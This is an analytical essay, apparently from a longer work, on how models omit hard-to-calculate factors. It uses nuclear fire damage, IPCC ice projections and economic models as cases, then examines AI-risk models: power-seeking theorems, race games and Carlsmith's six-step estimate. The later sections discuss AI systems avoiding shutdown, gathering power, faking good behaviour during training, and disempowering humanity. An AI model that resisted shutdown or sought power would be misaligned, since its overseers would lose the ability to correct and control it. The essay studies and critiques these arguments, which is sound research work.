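A nuclear explosion knocks buildings down with a blast wave and starts fires, which can merge into a firestorm. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) reports that investigators attributed most of the estimated 200,000 casualties in Hiroshima and Nagasaki to burns. Yet for decades, American planners counted only blast when they calculated what a weapon would destroy. The historian Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), traces this to organisations that concentrated on what they did well and left out what they did badly.

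*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, shows how the habit formed. By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts could give each type of target a vulnerability number and predict blast damage quite accurately. They knew bombs also started fires, but they thought fire depended on too many unpredictable things. Predicting blast damage also required less information about the target. In a well-known 1953 test, engineers made a house highly fire-resistant before exposing it to a nuclear explosion so they could measure the blast better. Such a test could only widen the gap between their knowledge of blast and of fire.

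Senior officials noticed the omission in 1960, when the military drew up its first unified nuclear war plan. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote that there would certainly be many firestorms. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the planners had neglected fire and fallout. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates worried that counting only blast had inflated the number of weapons the plan required. The planning staff nevertheless concluded in a 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur", and kept leaving them out. But leaving out a firestorm treats its probability as zero. A planner who gives it a 50% chance should count half the damage it would do.

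Leaving out fire damage made the arsenal larger. Suppose a plan calls for destroying 100 square kilometres and each weapon's blast destroys 10. If the blast areas don't overlap, the planners will ask for ten weapons. If fire doubles the area each weapon destroys, five are enough. In *City on Fire*, Eden (2004) argues that this omission allowed war planners to demand far more weapons than they needed. It also made the expected number of civilian deaths too low.

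Eden calls doubling a very conservative estimate. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage. In *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review of Eden's book, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) replied that the comparison depends on how high the bomb explodes, and that blast destroyed a larger area of Hiroshima than fire did. Zimmerman later apologised for getting the details of her main example wrong, but he kept his objection. For comparable blast effects, the height of the explosion should grow with the cube root of the bomb's power. Eden's 300-kiloton bomb is 20 times as powerful as the one that exploded about 1,800 feet above Hiroshima, so its equivalent height is about 5,000 feet. She put it at 1,500 feet, which favors fire in the comparison. The size of the omission therefore remains in dispute, though nobody in this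 exchange thinks it was zero.

Zimmerman also read Eden as alleging a conspiracy. In *Book Review on Fire*, an exchange in Physics Today, Eden (2005) denied this and said her subject was entrenched ways of thinking. Zimmerman himself blamed inertia, and pointed out that reliable methods for calculating mass fires didn't appear until the 1980s. But fire was hard to calculate partly because so few people had tried, which weakens his defence. A specialist who had spent decades studying blast wrote in the same exchange that early planning might have been different if people had put as much effort into fire.

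The physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small did try, and concluded in 1983 that fire predictions could be as reliable as blast predictions. The planning staff nevertheless ended the research in the early 1990s. Its deputy director, Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, said that "fire is gravy", meaning that it makes everything worse, so nobody needs to measure it. This was reasonable for judging whether a target would be destroyed, since leaving out fire adds a margin of safety, but poor for deciding how many weapons to buy or estimating how many people would die.

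The omission of fire from assessments of nuclear war has not been fully corrected. Frankel and colleagues wrote in 2015 that traditional military assessments omit it. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), fire and its emissions are still among the more uncertain steps in estimating a nuclear war's effects on the environment.

### Ice in the sea-level projections

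In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions and on the model. It had models of how seawater expands as it warms, how glaciers shrink, and how snowfall and melting change the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, but no adequate model of how those ice sheets might slide faster into the sea.

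The range did include some ice flow, because the IPCC assumed that the extra flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate. In the best estimates for the highest-emission scenario, this contributed only 3 of the 40 centimetres of rise. Expansion added 28 and glaciers 12, while snowfall and melting on the ice sheets together subtracted 3. If the flow increased in proportion to warming, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres. The IPCC said it couldn't rule out more, and that it knew too little to give a best estimate.

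In its 2001 report, the IPCC judged rapid ice-sheet changes very unlikely this century. Scientists then saw glaciers speeding up in Greenland and Antarctica, so by 2007 they had new evidence of a danger but no established way to calculate it.

The IPCC stated the omission openly. In the summary for policymakers, the heading above the figures read "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text gave the extra 10 to 20 centimetres. But many news articles gave the range without the warning, as RealClimate (2007), a website run by climate scientists, complained the next month. Some presented the range as good news because its top figure had fallen from 88 centimetres in the previous report to 59.

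That comparison was wrong because the 88 included an allowance of 18 centimetres for uncertainty about ice. Without it, and with the same end date and the same kind of range, the old figure would have been about 62. Scientists' expectations had barely changed, and they had become less certain about the ice. The figure only seemed to improve because the uncertainty was now described in the text instead of included in the number.

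The German delegation had proposed removing the guess about ice flow from the range so readers could see exactly what the figures covered. Nobody supported this, partly because the IPCC's authors couldn't recalculate the numbers quickly. The change would have made the table clearer but lowered its figures slightly, so a journalist who ignored the heading would have been even more mistaken.

Nobody will know how large the omission was until the 2090s. There was also reason to doubt the models because the sea had risen about 50% faster between 1961 and 2003 than they implied, and scientists couldn't fully explain why. *Toward a new generation of ice sheet models* was among the early calls for better models, and the IPCC's next major report, in 2013, included rapid ice flow in its projected ranges.

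### Financial collapse in economic models

In *Where Danger Lurks*, Olivier Blanchard (2014), then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, describes how his field misled itself before the financial crisis of 2008. In the 1970s, economists learned to solve models in which people and firms make the best forecasts they can. The mathematics was manageable only if the economy was roughly linear, meaning that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. Blanchard says that economists adopted this assumption for technical reasons and then came to believe that the world worked that way.

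A linear model fitted to a bank's small losses leaves out the effects of insolvency. If a bank has assets worth 100 and debts of 92, it can lose 2 or 4 and survive, perhaps lending a little less. If it loses 9, it can't repay everyone, so its creditors rush to withdraw their money, and other banks that lent to it may fail too. An economist who fits a straight line to the small losses will predict that a loss of 9 is only four and a half times as bad as a loss of 2.

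Economists knew about bank runs and taught them in ordinary courses, often to show how deposit insurance had largely solved the problem. They also knew that foreign investors had suddenly abandoned some countries, but they saw this as a problem for poorer economies. Blanchard calls such situations "dark corners" and says his colleagues thought these were far away. Output and employment in rich countries became steadier from the early 1980s, so for a quarter of a century little happened to change their minds.

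Difficulty explains only part of the omission, because the benign view survived even after economists developed techniques for handling nonlinear models. The economist Frank Hahn kept telling Blanchard that linear models, including Blanchard's own, were "Mickey Mouse" models. Equitable Growth's *Trapped in the 'Dark Corners'* (2014) notes that post-Keynesian economists had made similar objections in the 1980s.

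Blanchard thinks that if banks had held more capital and finance had been less opaque, the fall in US house prices would have caused a mild American recession at worst, instead of a global crisis. Nobody can test this. In his account, financial firms and regulators also underestimated the risks, so they let the system become more fragile, and the danger grew partly because people treated it as absent. The other two cases lack this mechanism, since leaving an ice sheet out of an IPCC table, for example, doesn't make it slide faster.

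Since the crisis, economists have added more of the financial system to their standard models. Blanchard doubted that they could soon build one model of both normal times and collapse. He suggested keeping the existing models for normal times, using separate ones to warn of a collapse, and setting policy to keep the economy well away from the dark corners. More recently, Central Banking's *Dark corners* reported that central banks were still struggling with their models and scenarios.

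This is the clearest of the three cases for premise 3, because Blanchard admits he made the mistake himself. But it is one economist's account, written six years after the crisis, of what a whole profession believed.

### Why the warnings failed

In each case somebody knew about the omission, so ignorance can't explain it. Burke put his objections in a secret report to the Navy's high command and Kistiakowsky sent his to the president, but the planning staff kept using a method that did not count fire damage. Economists discussed bank runs in the classroom but left them out of their main models. The IPCC did the most to warn its readers, but its warning was lost when people copied the figures without the heading.

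A caveat can still help someone who reads it. An engineer with the IPCC's full summary could have designed a sea wall for 79 centimetres of average sea-level rise instead of 59, but one with only a newspaper report would not have known to do so. The older figure of 88 centimetres included a small allowance for ice, so everyone who repeated the number passed the allowance on, even unknowingly. The drawback was that this mixed a rough guess with better-founded estimates, which is what RealClimate disliked about the 2007 range.

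Google DeepMind's safety strategy openly leaves out structural risks, which is evidence against premise 3 for the people who wrote the strategy. It is much weaker evidence for people who see only a summary of the strategy or a single figure taken from it.

### How often scientists mention high temperatures

Climate science also allows a rough comparison of how likely an outcome is with how much attention it gets. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted how often IPCC reports mentioned each level of warming. They compared the counts with published probabilities for a world with 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, up from about 410 at the time. Warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but got just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability and got less than 1% of the mentions.

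*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) extended the count to every IPCC report since the first. The first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2°C, but in the sixth, only 14% of the mentions were above 2°C. This appears to be the latest count.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumed future. The world would reach 550 parts per million if governments carried out their stated plans. At that level, the mentions and the probabilities roughly match, excluding the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C. The count is also crude because a program searched for numbers followed by "°C". One of the three mentions of 8°C in a long report on climate impacts referred to the temperature that suits salmon. Such errors are more common at high temperatures, so the true gap may be wider.

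A critic who commented on the 2022 paper raised a more serious problem. Most studies of climate impacts use a scenario called RCP8.5, in which very high emissions lead to about 4.3°C of warming. Someone who counted scenarios instead of temperatures might conclude that scientists pay too much attention to extreme warming. Jehn replied that mentions of RCP8.5 rose only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, while the shift in the temperatures mentioned was much larger. That reply covers only the change over time, so the critic's point about how often scientists use RCP8.5 still stands. Counting mentions of temperatures is easy to do with a program, but it may be a poor way to measure what scientists study.

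Both papers mainly attribute the pattern to politics, since governments had agreed to aim for 1.5 or 2°C and wanted to know what those targets involved. Neither suggests that 3°C is harder to model. A mismatch between attention and probability alone therefore does not establish premise 1, which is about ease. For the same reason, counts of AI safety papers cannot establish it on their own.

### The omissions nobody remembers

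The omissions of fire, ice and bank runs from models are well known because these factors mattered, or might matter. If a model leaves out 50 factors and two turn out to be important, historians will write about those two. The cases therefore show that treating a factor nobody has calculated as zero can be a serious mistake, but not how often it is one.

The same sources contain omissions that seem harmless. In 2007 the IPCC left thawing permafrost out of its sea-level range, but the thaw would add only about 5 millimetres this century, less than 1% of the top of that range. Frankel and colleagues describe how models in the 1970s implied that nuclear explosions would damage the ozone layer, an effect military scientists hadn't considered. In 1982 the writer Jonathan Schell warned that this damage could end human life. But a 1973 study had found no loss of ozone during the peak years of nuclear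 testing, and a 1976 study of Soviet and Chinese tests found no significant effect. Arsenals have also shrunk since then, though a few researchers still think that even a regional nuclear war could seriously damage the ozone layer.

The war planners used zero for fire because they had no calculation. The zero for permafrost did rest on a calculation, since someone had made a rough estimate before the IPCC dropped it.

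### An idea that economists lost for thirty years

When researchers insist on formal models, they can lose knowledge their field once had. Paul Krugman, in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, compares this with European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century mapmakers filled the interior with details from travellers' reports, some of them real, such as rivers and cities, and some false, such as men with mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers accepted only what reliable observers had measured. This made the coastline accurate but left the interior blank, and people came to imagine it as empty.

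Krugman thinks something similar happened to an idea that Paul Rosenstein-Rodan published in 1943. A modern shoe factory in a poor country may fail because too few people can afford shoes. If many industries modernise together, their workers can buy one another's goods and all the factories can succeed. The argument needs economies of scale (large factories produce more cheaply than small ones), which economists of the 1950s didn't know how to put into a model of a whole economy. By the 1970s, when Krugman was a student, the idea seemed meaningless. A rival theory by Arthur Lewis inspired many papers, although Krugman thinks it was less interesting and had weak evidence for one of its main assumptions. Lewis left out economies of scale, so other economists could model his theory with the tools they had. This is close to a direct observation of premise 1.

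In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found a simple way to model the older idea. In Krugman's version, the country's workers are divided equally among the goods, and a worker using traditional methods makes one unit. A modern factory needs a fixed number of workers, F, before it makes anything, and then c workers for each unit. It sells at the same price as traditional producers but must pay higher wages.

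Suppose there are 100 workers for each good, modern wages are 1.3 times traditional ones, and a modern factory needs 30 workers (F) plus 0.5 workers per unit (c). A factory that modernises alone can sell only 100 units. It needs 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 workers, who cost 80 × 1.3 = 104, so it loses 4. If every industry modernises, each employs its 100 workers and makes (100 − 30) / 0.5 = 140 units. Wages come to 130, and each factory makes a profit of 10. Because modernising alone loses money, the country can stay poor even though everyone in it is rational and well informed.

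In the model, the trap is only possible, whereas Rosenstein-Rodan's verbal argument had made it sound inevitable. With these numbers, the trap requires modern wages between 1.25 and 1.4 times traditional ones. Below that range, a single factory can profit alone, so the country needs no coordinated push. Above it, factories lose money even if they all modernise together.

Krugman concludes that the lost decades may have been unavoidable if economics was to progress. He doubts that rejecting formal models would have worked better, since the economists who did so, such as Albert Hirschman, lost their influence. But Krugman builds models himself, and he may underrate what people who don't use them know. He advises modellers to look for good ideas among those people, but admits that he can't think of any such ideas.

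Even Hayek accepted this use of mathematics. He praised algebra for describing the general pattern of a market when nobody knows the numbers, but objected when economists claimed they could calculate the numbers too. The 1989 model describes the pattern of a poverty trap, but economists would have to measure a particular country's wages and factories to learn whether it is in one.

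## Rational agents, races and chains of probabilities: three clean models of AI risk

Three simple models have been especially influential in AI risk research. One describes a perfectly rational agent, another a race between developers, and the third a series of steps that ends in catastrophe. Whether using one of them amounts to a ludic fallacy depends on what the model leaves out and what people have concluded from it.

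### Why an advanced AI might maximize something

The usual reason for expecting an advanced AI to behave like a utility maximizer is that an agent that doesn't can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C, then B, then A again. The agent is now $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

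In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage's axioms extend this to cases where the agent isn't given the probabilities. Some argue that if designers and competitors weed out AI systems that waste resources, the surviving systems should look more and more like maximizers.

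But an agent with circular preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right trades in the right order, and it could stop after the first cycle of trades. The theorem also places no limit on what the utility function is about. A robot that twitches forever is consistent, because it maximizes a function that gives the highest score to histories in which it twitches. Consistency alone therefore doesn't make an agent ambitious. Anyone arguing that consistent agents are dangerous must also show that power would be useful for most of the goals an agent might have.

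### Six ways to reward a robot

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove this using a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent's choices. The model has a list of states, a list of actions, and fixed rules for where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that in every state it takes the action that yields the most reward in the long run.

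A very small example contains the main idea. A robot stands in a doorway and has two options. It can shut down, in which case it stays off forever, or it can enter a room with two spots, A and B, and settle in whichever it likes. Suppose the robot is so patient that only its final state matters. Take any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them to "off", A and B:

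| Reward for off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |

The robot stays on in four of the six cases, and the same would be true for any other three numbers. If the room had 99 spots, shutting down would be best in only one case out of 100.

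Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

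If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Standing at A or B has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The paper also describes a room where the agent can stay in one spot but visit the other only every second step. For a very patient agent, the power there is 7/12, between the other two.

The general theorem replaces the six cases with every possible reshuffling of a reward function among the states. Suppose relabelling the states would turn all the long-run outcomes of one choice into some of the outcomes of another. Then, under certain conditions, at least as many reshufflings favour the choice with more outcomes as the one with fewer. Shutting down usually leads to a single permanent outcome, so most reshufflings favour avoiding it. The theorem applies to the video game Pac-Man, where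 staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

One of the paper's counterexamples shows that this isn't true by definition. An agent chooses between a road that leads to three possible endings and another that leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives it more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. An agent whose favourite ending lies on the direct road has no reason to keep the third one available.

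### From staying on to taking over

Turner and colleagues were fairly careful about what they had proved. Their results cover optimal policies in a finite world the agent can fully observe, and they note that learned policies are rarely optimal. They write that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They label the further step, from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at other agents' expense, a conjecture. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in a 2022 sequel, which covers many kinds of agent that someone can redirect by changing a reward or some other setting.

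In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad asks how far such a theorem can support a forecast of catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power helps with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue some power, and that many agents will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim doesn't establish the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

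Thorstad's best objection is that the theorem's result depends on how states are counted. Suppose a designer replaces the robot's "off" state with ten connected states, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep, which the robot can never leave once it enters. Thorstad calls this Dreamland. There are now 12 places where the robot could end up, and the best of them is in Dreamland for 10 out of every 12 assignments of rewards. The theorem now implies that giving up control of the outside world is usually optimal, although the robot's abilities and training haven't changed. If a sensible agent would treat ten ways of counting sheep as much the same thing, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

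He also points out that an agent maximizes its own values, and that most reshufflings of those values are irrelevant unless training could easily have produced them instead. There are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but a person who helps her across the street didn't avoid robbing, blackmailing or murdering her by luck. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that this may be hard.

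Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. We can infer little from a chatbot's answer about an imaginary case about what an agent would do during a long task with a badly chosen target. The argument for shutdown avoidance also doesn't depend on counting, because a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it while switched off. This particular goal gives it a reason to stay on, though the reason may be slight and the theorem doesn't measure its strength.

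The model also fixes the rules of the world before the agent acts. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object that people, institutions and other AI systems change what they do once a new system is in use, so the chance that an action leads to a given result depends on the agent's own policy. In the doorway example, an engineer who saw the robot avoiding the off switch might install a second switch or cut the robot's power. In a real company, she might instead find that customers had become so dependent on the robot that nobody would let her turn it off.

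### One agent or many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects the picture of advanced AI as a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that AI research produces systems for particular tasks, and that companies could use such systems to automate AI research itself. One service might translate documents, another might design chips, and a third might test the first two. On this view, such services could together do everything a superintelligent agent could, without any of them having long-term goals of its own, so the rational agent is a poor default model of advanced AI.

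Developments since then have only partly supported Drexler. Companies have built general-purpose agents as well as specialised services, because customers want to hand over whole projects, but most of these agents still work on bounded tasks that a person or another program sets. A collection of services can still do harm that no single service is meant to cause, so his alternative deals more convincingly with one danger than with AI risk in general.

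### Turner's second thoughts

Alexander Turner, the theorem's first author, later became a harsh critic of it. In the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". In a footnote, he called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers on them.

He traces the mistake to the word "reward". The theorem borrows its language from reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system accordingly. Many people, including Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence*, inferred that the trained system would want high scores. Turner says the score mostly controls how strongly each piece of training changes the network. Whether the trained system cares about scores, or anything else in particular, is a separate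 empirical question.

The essay mainly attacks a related argument about deception. According to this argument, more possible goals would lead an AI to fake good behavior in training than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce an AI that is faking. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who point out that far more functions fit a set of worked addition problems and then fail on new ones than fit the set and add correctly. By the same logic, a neural network trained on the problems should almost never learn to add, yet networks do learn to add. Predicting what training will produce requires knowing which solutions it tends to find, and counting the possible solutions doesn't show that.

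Turner limited his argument to models that developers had not deliberately trained as autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about training a system for a very long time on outcomes alone, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks, so the case he set aside is now common.

His account shows that readers made a mistake as well as authors. The paper stated its limits, but people could still cite a theorem as though it had settled a question about real machines. Turner blames misleading vocabulary rather than the ease of proving theorems, so his account doesn't directly support premise 1 of the charge against the field, that ease decides what researchers study. He now worries about misuse by states and people who turn AI systems into agents for large projects, as well as competitive pressure to automate economic decisions and the concentration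 of power in opaque systems. A theorem about a single agent in a fixed world can't represent either of the last two.

### Do models fail coherently?

Researchers have begun to measure how far real systems resemble consistent agents. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and their choices fitted a utility function more closely. This supports the rational-agent model to some extent, though choosing between two outcomes described in text is very different from pursuing one of them for a week.

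In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied how frontier models fail by giving them the same tasks repeatedly and separating two kinds of error. A model asked repeatedly to book the cheapest flight makes a systematic error if it books the same expensive airline every time, as one would expect from an agent with the wrong goal. If it picks a different wrong flight on each attempt, its error is mostly random. The paper calls the random share of the error "incoherence".

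The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less coherent than smaller ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The two results are compatible, since a model can have stable preferences when answering short questions and still act incoherently in long tasks. But an average over failures may be the wrong statistic for catastrophic risk. If 999 failures out of 1,000 are random and one is a persistent attempt to gain control, that one could still do the most harm. The evidence suggests that the perfect maximizer poorly describes how current models usually fail, but it doesn't rule out that some system will come close enough to one to be dangerous.

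### A race with three payoffs

The second model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. Its rational agents are several teams of people competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

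| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and there is no disaster | 1 |
| Another team wins and there is no disaster | 1 − e |
| Disaster | 0 |

When enmity (e) is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. The weaker team gains nothing by letting the other win, so it cuts its safety to zero and scores 1.0. The stronger team can match that score with a safety level of 0.4. If ties go to the stronger team, it wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The stronger team would lose the race with more safety and only add risk with less, and the weaker team has no safety left to cut.

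Halving the enmity to 0.5 lets the leader raise its safety to 0.8. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of just under 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the weaker team has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 20% in this equilibrium, the safest of several at this enmity. In general, the leader's safety in the safest equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

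### When knowing more makes things worse

The paper's most surprising finding is that danger can grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The equilibrium formulas show this for two teams with enmity of 1, if each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2:

| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
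| Nothing, even about themselves | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning at full safety. Cutting safety slightly would improve its odds a little but make every victory more dangerous, and in this case the added danger cancels the benefit of better odds. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win without taking risks, so it takes them, and stronger teams have to respond. When both capabilities are public, a team with a narrow lead has to cut almost all its safety to stay ahead.

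The effect depends on the range of capabilities. If they range only from 0 to 1, so that skill matters less compared with safety, the three risks are 50%, 67% and 67%, and the last piece of information adds no risk. Adding teams also raises the risk. With a range of 0 to 2 and no information, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

The information in the model concerns only capability. A government that wants to enforce a safety rule needs to know what precautions companies are taking, and the model includes no government or inspections. The model therefore doesn't establish that AI companies should keep their progress secret, and using it to oppose disclosure in general would meet all the conditions for a ludic fallacy.

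### The moves the race leaves out

In the example with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0 and enmity of 1, the result depends heavily on which moves the teams are allowed. In the original equilibrium, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the weaker team gets nothing. Suppose the teams could sign a binding deal in which the leader builds its AI with full safety and gives the other team a fifth of the winnings. The leader would get 0.8 and the weaker team 0.2, so both would gain, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to zero. The original model excludes this deal because the teams can't bargain, share a prize or enforce a promise.

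A regulator could have the same effect without a deal. If the law required a safety level just above 0.6, the weaker team could no longer score 0.4, the leader's score at full safety. The leader would then choose full safety to avoid a disaster, although the law required much less. This assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that neither team can move its work elsewhere.

Leaks have the opposite effect. If the weaker team stole enough of the leader's work to halve the gap from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader could stay ahead only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, and the risk would rise from 60% to 80%. The model also leaves out accidents that frighten everyone before the race ends, research that lets teams work safely with less delay, and the possibility of leaving the race. Its most extreme assumption may be an enmity of 1, since most developers would prefer a rival's success to a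 disaster that includes them.

Later researchers restored some of these moves. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race over many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster but risk setbacks and, if caught, punishment. They found that when developers can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to prevail at society's expense, and regulation can help. In some longer races, taking risks benefits society, so a rule that always demands caution could do harm.

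The first model is still useful. It shows that a race can end in disaster even if every team dislikes disasters and calculates correctly, and that enmity, the number of teams and the size of the lead are worth changing. Its percentages depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, so they can't serve as forecasts.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith does intend his estimate as a forecast, though a loose one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he breaks one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. He deliberately avoids relying on utility maximization. His systems only need to outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

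| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
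| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reports the result as about 5%, but in a note added in May 2022 he said his estimate had risen above 10%. He calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

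Small errors in each probability can produce a large error in their product. If every figure in the table were ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product would be 12.7%. If each were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. Two people whose estimates differ by at most 20 points at each step can therefore differ about eightfold in their conclusions.

Drexler's view enters the calculation at step 2. Carlsmith gives this step a 20% chance of being false, mostly because specialised systems, or networks that don't really plan, could do most of the work people want. He therefore treats the agent as a hypothesis with a probability, whereas the power-seeking theorem assumes it.

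### Catastrophes outside the chain

The product covers only worlds in which all six steps happen. The total risk has another part:

total risk = chance that all six steps happen + chance of catastrophe in worlds where a step fails

By Carlsmith's figures, at least one step fails in about 95% of cases. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by some other route in those cases were also 5%, the total would rise by 4.7 percentage points to 9.9%, almost double the product of the step probabilities.

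The largest omissions may be in worlds that look safe in the table. The chain implies a 31% chance that the first two steps happen and the third fails, so that powerful systems exist and building ones that don't seek power is not much harder than building ones that do. A terrorist could still misuse such a system, and people could still gradually lose influence to systems that did what their owners wanted. These worlds add nothing to the chain's final risk estimate because it measures a different danger.

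Carlsmith acknowledges that his steps don't cover every AI risk. He notes that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one that didn't look attractive. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps. He also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which a misaligned system does harm without seeking power. Readers who quote his 5% as the total risk from AI ignore this limit.

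*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* argues that forecasts like Carlsmith's, which break a failure into a series of claims that must all be true, can miss important dangers. It also warns that analysts who weigh everyone's incentives tend to overlook obvious mistakes. If one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, preventing it requires the mistake to be obvious to everyone in a position to make it. Suppose 100 developers each have an independent 1% chance of overlooking a basic precaution. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63%, even if 99% of them would find the mistake embarrassing.

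In one of the essay's scenarios, a shock such as a war or pandemic exposes many AI systems that people depend on to conditions unlike those in their training. The systems behave badly at the same time, while the people who should be supervising them are busy with the shock. This could happen without any system trying to seize power. The essay doesn't estimate the probability of its scenarios, so it shows that the chain of probabilities leaves out some scenarios, but not how likely they are.

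### The trouble with multiplying

Other critics think the arithmetic itself misleads people. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one version of the problem the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Someone who wants to show that an event is unlikely can divide it into many stages, give each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiply them to get a tiny number, which can create great confidence that the event won't happen.

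Two habits make this worse. People are often reluctant to give any claim a probability above about 90%. Six steps at 90% each give a product of 53%. Splitting each step in two and giving all twelve 90% lowers the product to 28%, although the event is the same. People also struggle to judge a step as if all the earlier ones had already happened. If AI systems have caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, many safeguards have failed, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. If Carlsmith had not made this adjustment and had halved his figures for steps 4 and 5, his answer would have been 1.3%.

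He lists these problems himself and checks his estimate with a shorter version of the argument. It has three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The agreement with his earlier estimate is only partly reassuring, because he chose the new numbers after he had become used to the old ones and tried to keep the two sets consistent.

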